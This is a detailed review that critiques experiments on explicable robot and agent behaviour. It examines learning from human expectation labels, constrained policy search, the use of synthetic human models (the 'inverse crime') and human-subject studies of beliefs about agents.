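Most of the explicability scores are large and positive. A negative KL divergence can't be positive, and Gong and Zhang don't explain the discrepancy. Their formula for the score contains an unspecified constant, which could raise all the scores on a map by the same amount but wouldn't make them follow the returns so closely.

Subtracting each return from the explicability figure gives a clue:

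| Map | EPS | SAC | DRLHP | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | −0.66 | −4.89 | −1.50 | −4.74 |
| D2 | −1.97 | −4.65 | −2.34 | −4.89 |
| D3 | −2.08 | −2.59 | −0.03 | −2.70 |
| D4 | −0.20 | −2.50 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

None of the sixteen differences is positive, as expected if the printed figure is the return minus a KL divergence. The standard deviations are also consistent with this. On D3, DRLHP's standard deviation is 56.49 for returns and 56.44 for explicability, which would be a strange coincidence if the explicability figures didn't include the returns.

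If that guess is right, EPS would still match the observer better than SAC does on every map, though by only 0.51 on D3. But it would no longer come first on every map, because DRLHP would beat it on D3 and D4, and policy shaping on D4.

The guess also has problems. DRLHP averages −50.76 on D3, so it must often get stuck or fall. An observer who expects a smooth trip over the sand should find this very surprising, but a difference of −0.03 is too small to reflect that. Policy shaping also shouldn't be able to match her expectations perfectly on D4, where she is wrong about the dynamics. Gong's thesis reports the same experiments but doesn't settle the question, because its table of explicability scores repeats the returns for D1 and D2. Until someone recalculates the scores from the code, the trajectories are better evidence than the explicability figures.

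### How large the effect is

Whatever the figures measure, EPS leads SAC by 2.30, 1.10, 2.84 and 1.40 on the four maps. Their standard deviations range from 1.43 to 3.32. With 100 rollouts for each, the standard error of a difference is between about 0.2 and 0.4, so more rollouts of the same policies would probably give the same ranking.

These spreads come from rollouts, not repeated training, so they may not hold for newly trained policies. Gong and Zhang answered yes to the conference checklist's item on error bars, which listed variation across random seeds as an example, and pointed to this table.

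The returns on D3 suggest that training results do vary by a comparable amount. EPS earned 2.33 points more than SAC there, although SAC was trained on the engineered reward alone. SAC's bonus for random actions may explain some of the shortfall, but a well-trained SAC agent should have come close to EPS's return. The 2.33-point gap is larger than the explicability lead on three of the four maps.

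The effect may also be small because the test was mild. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that SAC scored well because their human models penalised its behaviour less than they could have. The observer didn't believe the world was much more random than it really was. A series of runs, each with an observer who believes more strongly in the danger, would show whether EPS pulls ahead of SAC as the disagreement grows. Such a series is easy to run with a synthetic human.

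The experiment succeeds as a recovery test for routes. The experimenters gave the human model a belief that the edges of pits are dangerous, and an agent that received only labels learned to keep away from the pit. The experiment doesn't show that the surrogate reward recovered the observer's probabilities. This would have been easy to check by comparing the learned value of a step with the correct log-probability, which the human model gives for any step. Gong and Zhang instead show a picture of the learned function, which they describe as too uncertain to guide the agent well by itself.

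Two other comparisons are missing. The expected policy has no score of its own, so a reader can't tell how much SAC could have improved. No agent was trained without the environment entropy, so there is no evidence that this unusual term helps.

### Adding limits on safety and return

Hanni and colleagues worry that an observer may expect dangerous behaviour. Their example is a passenger who expects a car joining a motorway to merge as fast as it can. Their method, Safe Explicable Policy Search (SEPS), therefore constrains both the safety cost and the task return.

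The agent learns by constrained policy optimization (CPO), which changes the policy in small steps. Before each step, the algorithm estimates how a small change to the policy's parameters would affect the surrogate reward, the return and the cost. It then takes the step that raises the surrogate reward most without breaking a limit. If the policy already breaks a limit, the algorithm changes it only to bring it back within that limit, without regard to the surrogate reward. CPO's usual solution handles a single limit, so Hanni and colleagues derived formulas for two. They also tried a general-purpose solver, but it failed to find solutions in a reasonable time.

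Hanni and colleagues assume throughout their experiments that the agent has a surrogate reward that captures what the user expects, and no synthetic human answers questions. In one task they describe this surrogate as the agent's own reward with one penalty removed. This is quite different from the log-probability that Gong and Zhang define. An agent does well under the surrogate reward if it collects what the user thinks is worth collecting, even if its exact movements are improbable.

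The simulated users differ from the agent about what it should seek or avoid, but they have no false beliefs about how it moves. Gong and Zhang's set-up is roughly the reverse, and neither experiment combines the two kinds of difference.

### PointGoal and PointButton

Both simulated tasks come from Safety-Gym, a collection of environments for testing safe reinforcement learning. In PointGoal, the agent has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The user doesn't know that these areas are dangerous, but thinks that some boxes nearby are fragile and expects the agent to keep clear of them. Hanni and colleagues compared SEPS with three agents:

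- AGT maximises only the task reward. It took the shortest path and pushed a box out of the way.
- HUM maximises only the surrogate reward. It avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards.
- EPS maximises the task reward plus $\lambda u_H$, with $\lambda=2$. It also avoided the boxes and entered the hazards, and its task return was unstable during training.

SEPS reached the goal while avoiding both the boxes and the hazards. This shows that the limits work, but outperforming the other agents on safety was easy because none of them was given the hazard costs. The agent called EPS is also not quite the method Gong and Zhang tested, because its stated objective leaves out both entropies.

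Hanni and colleagues report that SEPS also outperformed the others on the task and on the user's expectations. The limits can't have caused this, because an agent without limits can do anything a limited agent can. A well-trained AGT should therefore earn at least as much task reward as SEPS, and a well-trained HUM at least as much surrogate reward. Some baselines must have fallen short of their best policies. They used a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which may account for part of the gap.

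In PointButton, the agent has to reach a goal without hitting "gremlins", objects that move in fixed patterns. It can press two buttons on the way. The task reward gives points for pressing the buttons and reaching the goal but penalises moving away from the goal. The surrogate reward is the same without that penalty, so the user expects the agent to press both buttons first. Both rewards treat safety the same way here, so efficiency is the only source of conflict between the user's expectations and the agent's behaviour.

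All three agents in this task used CPO and had a limit on collisions, which makes the comparison fairer than in PointGoal. The first had no limit on return and pressed both buttons, which considerably reduced its task reward. The second also had no limit on return, but maximised a weighted sum of the surrogate and task rewards with $\lambda=3$. It pressed the nearer button and wandered on the way. The third, SEPS, pressed the nearer button and went on to the goal without wandering.

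For SEPS, Hanni and colleagues required an average return of at least 0.0 and an average collision cost of at most 2.5. Because the limits apply only to averages, an agent that has no collisions in nine runs and a collision cost of 25 in the tenth meets the cost limit exactly. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that meets these limits could still break a stricter rule, such as a limit on every trajectory.

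Weighting could still work despite the poor result for the weighted sum. In principle, if the limit on return affects the best policy, some value of $\lambda$ makes that policy optimal for the weighted sum too. The wandering could come from an unsuitable weight or from unstable training, and a sweep of $\lambda$ would help tell which.

The first version of the paper averaged three training runs for each method. A later version averages eight, which narrows the 95% confidence interval to about 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Unlike the spreads in Gong and Zhang's table, the spread across these runs shows how much the outcome depends on training.

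A recovery test of SEPS can only test optimisation, because the agent is given the expectations directly. The PointButton results show that adding the limit on return changes the agent's behaviour as intended. Testing whether SEPS recovers the best policy within the limits would require a task small enough to solve exactly, such as the two-path task.

### Setting a table

In the last experiment, a UR5 robotic arm helped a user set a dining table. The robot's task was to put cups anywhere on the table, but the user expected them close to where he was standing. A glass stood in the way, and reaching past it could tip it over. Hanni and colleagues gave the objects fixed positions and described each state by where the objects were and whether they had slipped.

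When the robot pursued only its own task, it put the cup down next to the glass, for which an empty plastic bottle stood in. When it followed only the user's expectation, it knocked the glass over. With the weighted sum, it picked up the glass, moved it aside and then placed the cup near the user. With SEPS, it was quicker, gently pushing the glass out of the way and then placing the cup where the user expected it.

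Neither model alone would have produced the behaviour of pushing the glass. The robot had no reason to touch the glass for its own task, and the user's expectation did not account for it. But the demonstration covers only one arrangement of objects, and Hanni and colleagues assumed the user's expectations here too. They left a study with human subjects for later, so it is still unknown whether people would expect the robot to push a full glass across the table.

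## What a result against a synthetic human cannot show

Gong and Zhang used the same human models to generate the labels and to score the agent. Their learner also assumes a softmax answering rule, which the labels presumably follow. A high score therefore shows that the method recovered what the experimenters built into those models. The score would be just as high if no real person shared the synthetic human's fear of pits.

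Researchers who work on inverse problems call this an "inverse crime". An inverse problem means working back from measurements to their cause, for example from scattered sound to the shape of the object that scattered it. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who used it for generating synthetic data and inverting them with the same model. They warned that this makes the inversion trivial, and wanted the data to come from a program with "no connection" to the one that solves the problem. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) explains that using one model for both may make a method's error look smaller than it is. Researchers still test for this. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains on waves simulated with an eighth-order numerical scheme, then tests on measurements from less accurate fourth- and sixth-order schemes.

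*Data driven regularization by projection* also argues that its own method avoids this problem, because it learns from examples and never uses the model that produced them. Gong and Zhang could make a similar argument, since their agent never sees the believed dynamics. That argument is fair for the observer's beliefs, but it doesn't cover the answering rule, which the learner assumes, or the score.

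### What a recovery test is good for

*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the electrical conductivity inside an object, calls recovery from data simulated with the same model a natural first test, and treats failure as a sign of a fault in the program. It calls for an independent model only at the next stage. The same order makes sense for explicability. A recovery test takes few resources and is exact because the experimenter knows every probability. A method that can't find a fear of pits when all its assumptions are true is unlikely to find one when some are false, so researchers can drop it before they recruit participants.

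The test could also be more thorough than it usually is. *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, a psychology paper, simulates 200 datasets with randomly drawn parameters and, for its best model, reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 between the recovered and real values. Gong and Zhang used one mistaken observer per map. Using two hundred observers with randomly drawn beliefs would show whether the method recovers small errors as well as large ones.

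Wirgin also defends the inverse crime because it can expose ambiguity. In his example, someone tries to locate a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. With a single frequency, infinitely many evenly spaced positions fit the data, even though the model is exactly right. A second frequency identifies the true position. The two-path task has a similar ambiguity. An observer who fears a slip and one who dislikes the edge give the same answers until the experimenter lowers the penalty for the pit. An experimenter who saw this ambiguity only in a mismatched test might blame the mismatch.

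A weaker defence is that a shared model can't distort comparisons between methods. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) admits that it arguably commits the inverse crime, but expects its ranking of training objectives to survive because the conditions were the same for all of them. The ranking did hold when the amount of blur in the test data changed. This argument works for methods that learn from the same labels, but not for comparing EPS with SAC, because only EPS learned from the model used for grading.

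### Crossing the models that answer with the models that score

An experimenter can train agents on labels from several observers and score every agent against all of them to find out how much a result depends on the match. In the two-path task, a small change to the observer has a large effect on her labels. If she has correct beliefs and the same rationality constant, the detour's log-probability advantage over a safe edge walk falls from 1.79 to about −0.04, and she calls the detour more expected 49% of the time instead of 86%.

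The table compares her with the observer who fears a one-in-three chance of slipping and the one who knows the edge is safe but dislikes it. Each agent is assumed to learn its observer's expectations perfectly and to maximise only the explicability score.

| Agent's training | Runs on the edge | Scored by: fears a slip | Scored by: dislikes the edge | Scored by: correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
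| Task reward only | 100% | −2.01 | −1.61 | −0.67 |
| Labels from "fears a slip" | 14% | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Labels from "dislikes the edge" | 20% | −0.08 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Labels from "correct beliefs" | 51% | −0.45 | −0.24 | 0 |

Swapping fear for dislike barely changes the scores, so the swap would be a poor test even though the two human models look very different. A good test needs scoring models that predict different behaviour.

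In the last column, the agent trained on the fearful observer's labels scores −0.30 and the task-reward agent scores −0.67. The first agent scores higher because it mixes the two paths, so the result doesn't show that learning the wrong beliefs helped. An agent that chose its path by coin toss at the start of each run would score almost exactly zero, because the observer with correct beliefs expects a nearly even mixture of the two. A random agent is therefore a useful control.

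Task reward further complicates the comparison, because wrong labels can happen to offset its pull. With a reconciliation weight of 2, the agent trained on the fearful observer's labels takes the edge in 31% of runs and scores −0.08 against the observer with correct beliefs. The agent trained on the labels of the observer with correct beliefs takes the edge in 74% of runs and scores −0.11 against that same observer. Experimenters should cross the models at several weights, including a high one.

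Adding scoring models takes very little work, since the experimenter can reuse the same rollouts and recalculate only the believed probabilities. The added models can also represent expectations in a different way. Mechergui and Sreedharan, for example, use limits on how often the agent visits certain states. If an observer expects the agent to visit the edge in at most one run in ten, the agent with the best KL score in the table's first scoring column violates her expectation, because it goes there in one run in seven.

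Psychologists use a similar design to check whether they can tell their models apart. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* simulates 200 participants with each model, fits every model to all the simulated behaviour, and tabulates which model fits best. A perfect result has ones on the diagonal, meaning that each model always best fits the behaviour it generated. In an explicability experiment, the diagonal shows whether the method can learn each observer's expectations, and the other entries show how quickly its advantage disappears with a different observer.

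An agent's advantage with one synthetic human can disappear completely with a different partner. Carroll et al. (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, paired agents with a learned model of human play in a game based on Overcooked, in which two players have to coordinate. A planner that took the human into account did better than one that didn't, but only when it had the exact human model it was playing with.

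*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), a later paper on the same game, splits recordings of human play 70/30, trains an imitation model on each part, and uses the second model only for evaluation. This stops an agent from benefiting from quirks of the model it trained with. The test is still fairly easy, because both models have the same architecture and learning method, so they probably share many mistakes. On one kitchen layout, the evaluation model learned from three recorded trials.

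### Assumptions worth breaking

A crossed design only helps if the experimenter knows which differences to try. The assumptions Gong and Zhang state are a good place to start, and with a synthetic human the experimenter can break them one at a time.

Synthetic human models assume that the observer only watches. Someone who shares a workspace with a robot also acts on her expectations, perhaps by stepping into a space she thinks the robot will leave free. An agent that scores well with an onlooker may therefore do badly with a partner. Carroll and colleagues found a related problem: agents that trained with copies of themselves played very well with those copies, but significantly worse with a human model than agents designed to play with it. An experimenter can test for this by letting the synthetic human move in the same environment, with her actions based on what she expects the agent to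 do, and measuring how well the pair performs.

With more than one observer, answers to the same question will conflict more often than the answering noise predicts. Suppose again that half the population knows the edge is safe and half believes the chance of slipping is two thirds. An agent that matches their average expectation takes the detour in 72% of its runs. It scores −0.11 against the first half and −0.56 against the second. An experiment can test for this by pooling the labels but reporting a separate score for each kind of observer.

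The assumption of noisy rationality fails when people's errors are biased in one direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference that used the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because she never considers a distant one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. To test this mismatch, an experimenter can generate labels from a similarly short-sighted observer without changing the learner. In real data, short-sightedness would show up as answers that fit the noisy-rationality model well when consequences come quickly and badly when they take longer.

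Gong and Zhang let the observer's reward differ from the agent's, but assume she knows the agent's goal. If she doesn't, she'll find the start of a run surprising and the rest less so, as the goal becomes clear. The experimenter can give the label-generating observer several possible goals and have her revise their probabilities after each action, while the scoring model uses only the true goal. A large drop in the score would mean that the agent had learned her uncertainty about the goal as if it were part of her expectations.

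An experimenter can easily test the assumption that the synthetic human sees everything by hiding things from her. If the two-path observer sees only whether the agent arrives or falls, every policy scores −0.07, because she expected an arrival in 14 runs out of 15 and gets one every time, whichever path the agent takes. An agent trained on her labels could learn nothing about her fear of the edge. A milder version of the problem appears when an agent scores much better on visible steps than on complete trajectories, which suggests that it does the surprising part out of sight.

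### Observers who learn by watching

Gong and Zhang also assume that the observer's false belief doesn't easily change as she watches. They consider this reasonable when the mistake comes from an ingrained bias, but note that a person who merely lacks information may revise her beliefs, so the agent would have to track those changes.

Fixed beliefs affect some agents' scores much more than others'. An agent that always takes the detour gives the two-path observer no evidence about the edge, so its score stays at −0.22. An agent that always takes the edge starts at −2.01. After ten safe walks, the observer puts the chance of slipping at one in 13, which raises the agent's score to −0.93 if we count only what she has learned about slipping. A scoring model with fixed beliefs would keep the score at −2.01, and so exaggerate the explicable agent's advantage over the baseline that experimenters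 usually compare it with.

Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a planner that anticipates these changes. It works in classical planning:

1. The experimenter lists features of the robot's model that the person might not know about. With $k$ features there are $2^k$ possible human models, and the planner starts with a probability for each.
2. After each robot action, the planner shifts probability towards the models under which a sensible robot might have taken it.
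3. It scores the next action by the probability that the action begins a plan the person would now consider, averaged over the models.
4. It chooses the plan with the best average score over all steps, minus a weighted cost.

In simulations of a block-stacking task with 16 models, the probability of the true model rose gradually over ten problems. Noise in the observations slowed the rise but didn't reverse it, even at 40%. On four further problems, the active plans had costs of 4, 6, 8 and 8, while plans made for a fixed human model had costs of 6, 7, 10 and 9. The active plans also had the highest or joint-highest explicability scores, but this result is partly circular, because the planner had optimised that score using the same model of belief change.

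Hanni and Zhang's study with people doesn't have that problem. They told 60 participants that it was early morning, to suggest light traffic, and showed them a taxi's schedule one passenger at a time. Distant passengers paid double, but traffic was in fact heavy. Each group of 20 saw one of three schedules and reported what they believed about the traffic after each pickup:

| Schedule | Passengers | Payoff | Active explicability | Reported traffic |
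|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | two distant, two near | 5.2 | 0.123 | mixed |
| Explicable, fixed beliefs | four distant | −2.4 | 0.161 | light |
| Active explicable | one distant, three near | 4.2 | 0.143 | heavy |

The active schedule corrected the participants' mistake but slightly reduced the payoff, while the schedule designed for fixed beliefs sustained the mistake and lost money. This is evidence that people revise their beliefs about an agent's situation within a few observations. It may overstate how readily they do so unprompted, since the researchers asked about traffic at every step and had mentioned that the taxi had information about current conditions.

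An experimenter collecting labels can check for such changes by repeating some early questions at the end of training. With a synthetic human, she can let the observer that generates the labels learn, then score the agent against both the observer's initial beliefs and its final ones.

### How far an error in the human model spreads

No synthetic human will match people exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the human model causes a small error in what the agent learns. The main theoretical results come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions. They apply to expectation labels only by analogy.

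Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first show that for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose real reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, which seems right.

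They then prove a more hopeful result. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where the constant $c$ comes from the condition. Roughly, the condition means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. Where it holds, a better human model guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

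For a person with false beliefs about the dynamics, they also bound the divergence on the right-hand side by a multiple of the error in those beliefs. This multiple can be very large. In the two-path task with a discount factor of 0.99, if the learner wrongly assumes that the observer has correct beliefs, the bound is about 58,000, while the actual divergence at the choice between the paths is 0.21. The bound shows that the divergence shrinks as the beliefs improve, but it is useless for estimating how large the divergence is.

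Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative. In three gridworlds, the agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the simulated person underestimated how often this happened. In Lunar Lander, the simulated person misjudged the engines' power. In both settings, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then trained an imitation policy on landings by ten people. As they moved the assumed human model step by step towards this policy, the reward estimate improved. These results are encouraging, but each experiment inferred only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and a surrogate reward with thousands of parameters can be wrong in many more ways. Real improvements to a human model also won't move it directly towards the correct one.

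Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling a reward can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its opposite are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies alike. By this measure, the standard models of human behaviour can't guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed dynamics or discount factor is even slightly wrong.

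The two-path task shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer's reward also includes 100 points for each safe edge walk and −200 for each fall. If she believes the chance of falling is one third, the two cancel on average, so she behaves as she would without them. An agent that never falls, however, would earn the 100 points every time. If the amounts were instead 10,000 and −20,000, an observer who believes the chance is 33% rather than one third would value the edge path 100 points more. A learner that assumes she believes it is one third would badly misread her reasons for choosing that path.

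This result concerns guarantees over all possible rewards, so it doesn't show that large errors are common, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid them. Explicability is less vulnerable to this problem than preference learning because the extra points that cancel in the observer's mind don't change what she expects. A surrogate reward learned from her labels therefore remains correct for predicting her expectations. The problem can recur when a designer separates her reward from her beliefs and uses it elsewhere.

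In Skalse and Abate's analysis, assuming the wrong rationality constant for a noisily rational person doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies. The error can still matter in EPS, where a surrogate reward of the wrong size acts like a change in the reconciliation weight.

### A model broad enough to include the truth

A learner may not need an exact human model if it has a sufficiently broad one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops this idea for learners that try to infer a person's values from her feedback. Each human model specifies which features she cares about, which of them each trajectory actually has, which she believes it has, and which rewards she might hold. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows. If the learner's model covers the person's exact model and is complete,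 meaning that the feedback leaves only one possibility for her true values, the learner can recover those values without knowing the exact model.

Completeness depends on what people are shown. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer judges four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them, so her feedback is compatible with a reward for security flaws. If the learner knows which flaw she noticed, adding a fifth piece whose flaw she does notice rules out that reward, even though she still misses the first flaw.

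A model can also be less useful because it allows too many possible rewards. In another example, a hand and a button are on a 2-by-2 grid, and a person sees them only from below. A model that allows any reward for pressing the button includes her real one, but it also allows a reward in one position and an equal penalty in its mirror image. She can't tell the two positions apart from below, so the reward and penalty cancel, and no feedback can rule out these possibilities. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that mirror images have equal rewards.

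In the two-path task, a learner that allows any believed chance of slipping and any dislike of the edge can represent all three observers in the crossed table, but its model isn't complete, because it still can't separate fear of slipping from dislike of the edge. The results on covering are purely theoretical, and the main ones assume that the person's numerical evaluation of every observation is available. In practice, an experimenter can test a learner by generating labels from an observer deliberately left out of its model, such as a short-sighted one. If the learner fits those labels well but predicts her answers badly in a new task, its model was flexible enough to hide the mistake even though it didn't include her.

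## Comparing synthetic humans with people

Testing one synthetic human against another can't show whether real people hold the simulated beliefs or would give the same answers. The evidence from people comes from experiments with different aims, and very little of it concerns expectation labels.

### Do beliefs about the dynamics change feedback?

Shaheen and colleagues designed their trial with 211 participants to answer this. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a walk to a cookie across a 6-by-12 grid with 12 to 25 holes. The researchers solved each of 20 maps twice, once for stable ground, where Elfie always goes where she means to, and once for slippery ground, where she has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole when she is next to one. The observer in the two-path task assumes the same chance of slipping. Both versions of each map have the same rewards, so the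 best routes differ only because of the ground.

The trial ran as follows:

1. Everyone saw pictures of dry grass and of ice. The researchers then randomly gave each person one of the two settings for the rest of the session.
2. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and on one well away from them. They also drew routes of their own. These answers served as a baseline.
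3. A text message told them, at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes.
4. They rated the risk of slipping again.
5. They gave three types of feedback in random order, on five maps each. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that forced Elfie to replan.

The researchers scored feedback by how close the resulting routes came to the best routes for slippery ground and how far they were from those for stable ground. They then used mediation analysis, which splits the message's effect on feedback into a part that passes through the rated risk and a remainder. The first part is the product of two estimates: how much the message changed the rated risk, and how much feedback changed with the rated risk among people who read the same message. The table gives the effects of the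 "stable" message compared with the "slippery" one, in standard deviations:

| | Grass pictures | Ice pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Message's effect on rated risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Change in cautious feedback per unit of rated risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect on feedback through rated risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| 95% interval for that effect | −0.92 to −0.29 | −0.55 to −0.15 |
| Remaining effect on feedback | −0.48 | −0.66 |

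Adding the two parts gives a total effect of about one standard deviation in both settings. Rated risk accounts for 56% of it with the grass pictures and 33% with the ice. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the settings or between the three types of feedback. They conclude that switching from comparisons to corrections, for example, wouldn't remove the influence of false beliefs. The effects in the two settings could still differ, because the interval for the difference runs from −0.64 to 0.10.

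The total effect is causal because the messages were randomly assigned. The split is less certain because the risk ratings were not randomised. A cautious person might both rate the edge as dangerous and choose long routes, and the baseline answers only partly correct for this. One question with five possible answers is also a crude measure of belief, so some of the remaining effect may come from beliefs. The wording could explain some of it too. The researchers tried to describe the ground without telling people what to do, but one message began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!".

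These results support the central assumption behind a synthetic human with false dynamics. They also count against generating its labels from summed reward, since false beliefs don't affect such labels. But assigning the same belief to everyone who read a given message would oversimplify these participants. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random reader of the "slippery" message gave more cautious feedback than a random reader of the "stable" one only about four times in five.

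Nearly all the participants (97%) were affiliated with Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. A more important limit for explicability is that the researchers supplied the beliefs. The trial shows how people act on a belief about slipping, but not what they would believe about an unfamiliar robot without being told. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that the messages were also much starker than most everyday misconceptions. In the comparison game, people picked the route they preferred, not the one they expected Elfie to take.

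### Beliefs about the agent's ability

A person can understand the environment perfectly and still misjudge the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that people's beliefs about that ability affect which behaviour they prefer. Its model of how people choose resembles the regret model, but it values each action by what would happen if the agent then followed the policy the person believes it has, instead of the best policy. For example, a shortcut beside a cliff is a good choice for an expert driver and a bad one for a clumsy driver, even if both get through safely in the clips being compared.

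To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving ($p=0.015$, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there were no ties, this effect size means that a random person from the crash group was more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time.

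This effect is smaller than in the Elfie trial, and the evidence for it is weaker. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so the study can't show which video changed people's answers. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the quality checks, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The researchers give reasons for both exclusions, but the result may not hold for people who are less sure of their answers.

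The paper also uses simulated labellers to test how a wrong belief about an agent's ability affects the agent's return. An agent on a small grid with cliffs took random actions at a fixed rate, and the labeller assumed either the right rate or a wrong one. When the agent never acted randomly, its average return was 7.92 if the labeller assumed the right rate and 1.71 if the labeller assumed a rate of 30%. Accurate beliefs gave the best return at three of the four rates tested. At the fourth, where the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, the return was higher with a labeller that assumed it never did.

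The researchers therefore advise showing labellers videos of the current agent's behaviour before asking for their preferences. This makes sense when the labels should describe good behaviour, but in an explicability experiment it could correct the expectations that the agent has to learn. In such an experiment, labellers should see the videos only if the people who will eventually watch the agent will also have seen it before.

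### Do people like behaviour fitted to their expectations?

Gong and Zhang tested EPS with people in a simulated motorway scene. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the agent can accelerate, brake, idle or steer to either side. On a sleety road, braking works poorly, so immediately steering into the next lane earns the highest return.

Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people online for the training phase and excluded one who failed a check for careless answers. The participants watched the car brake on a normal road and then read that it was driving in sleet. Asked to choose the clip that best matched their expectation, 12 of the remaining 14 chose one in which the car still slowed down effectively. Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of things that come easily to mind. The study may have strengthened that bias, since everyone had just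 watched the brakes work. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who expect normal braking runs from 57% to 98%.

The agents then learned from the participants' answers to further comparisons. The paper calls these answers expectation labels, but in Gong and Zhang's supplement the participants select their "preferred" behaviour from pairs that the researchers chose by hand. It is therefore unclear how consistently people answered the question about expectation.

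New participants rated the trained agents from 1 to 10, and 11 gave valid responses. They knew that the road was sleety:

| Agent | Behaviour | Mean rating (standard deviation) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
| SAC | Changes lane at once | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |
| DRLHP | Brakes and stays in its lane | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |

Using new raters was a good choice, because an agent can't earn a high rating from them by learning the quirks of particular labellers. The statistics are less convincing. Gong and Zhang report $p=0.037$ from an analysis that treats the 33 ratings as if they came from 33 people, although each person rated all three agents. Comparing the agents within each rater could strengthen or weaken the result, depending on how each rater's scores are correlated.

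Even if the independence assumption holds, the test shows only that the three agents' ratings are not all equal. The published means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.01 for EPS against SAC, before correcting for multiple comparisons, and about 0.09 for EPS against DRLHP. This is fair evidence that raters preferred EPS to SAC, which ignored people, but only weak evidence that they preferred it to DRLHP, which learned from people's answers alone.

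The raters also judged how much they preferred each behaviour, not how much they expected it. If the DRLHP agent learned the expectation labels well, its behaviour should be the most expected of the three, since only those labels influenced its training. Its lower rating may reflect that it came dangerously close to the car in front. The study supports combining people's expectations with an engineered reward, but it does not directly measure explicability. No agent learned from a synthetic human either, so the study can't show whether the simulated observers on Gong and Zhang's four maps resemble people.

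### Which human model makes an agent easier to read?

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) compares agents built on two models of an observer. Both observers see an agent's moves and infer its goal, but one assumes that the agent always takes the shortest path, while the other assumes that it moves the way people do.

To build the second model, the researchers had 190 people play 30 games each on an 8-by-8 grid and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network predicted 79% of the moves by players it hadn't trained on, while the shortest-path assumption predicted 45%. The researchers then trained agents to reach their goals while making those goals clear to one observer or the other.

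In the next experiment, 300 people watched short sequences of four to eight moves and guessed the agents' goals. They guessed correctly only about 55% to 60% of the time when the agents weren't trained to make their goals clear. Training an agent with either observer model improved the guesses, and the model based on human movement improved them more. Yu and colleagues call this kind of clarity explicability, but in Chakraborti and colleagues' terms it is legibility, because the watcher doesn't know the goal.

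The better model was still poor at predicting what people would guess. In a simpler task with two possible goals, 200 people guessed the goals of randomly chosen sequences. The shortest-path observer matched 50% of their guesses, the rate expected by chance, and the observer based on human movement matched 58%. Yu and colleagues also report cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. The shortest-path observer scored 0.93 and the observer based on human movement scored 0.75. An observer that always gave both goals equal odds would have scored 0.69, assuming natural logarithms.

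Both observers were therefore far too confident. An experimenter could correct this by making the synthetic human's answers noisier, much like lowering the rationality constant $\kappa$ for expectation labels. The overconfident model still led to agents that people found easier to read, so for training it may only need to identify which behaviour is clearer.

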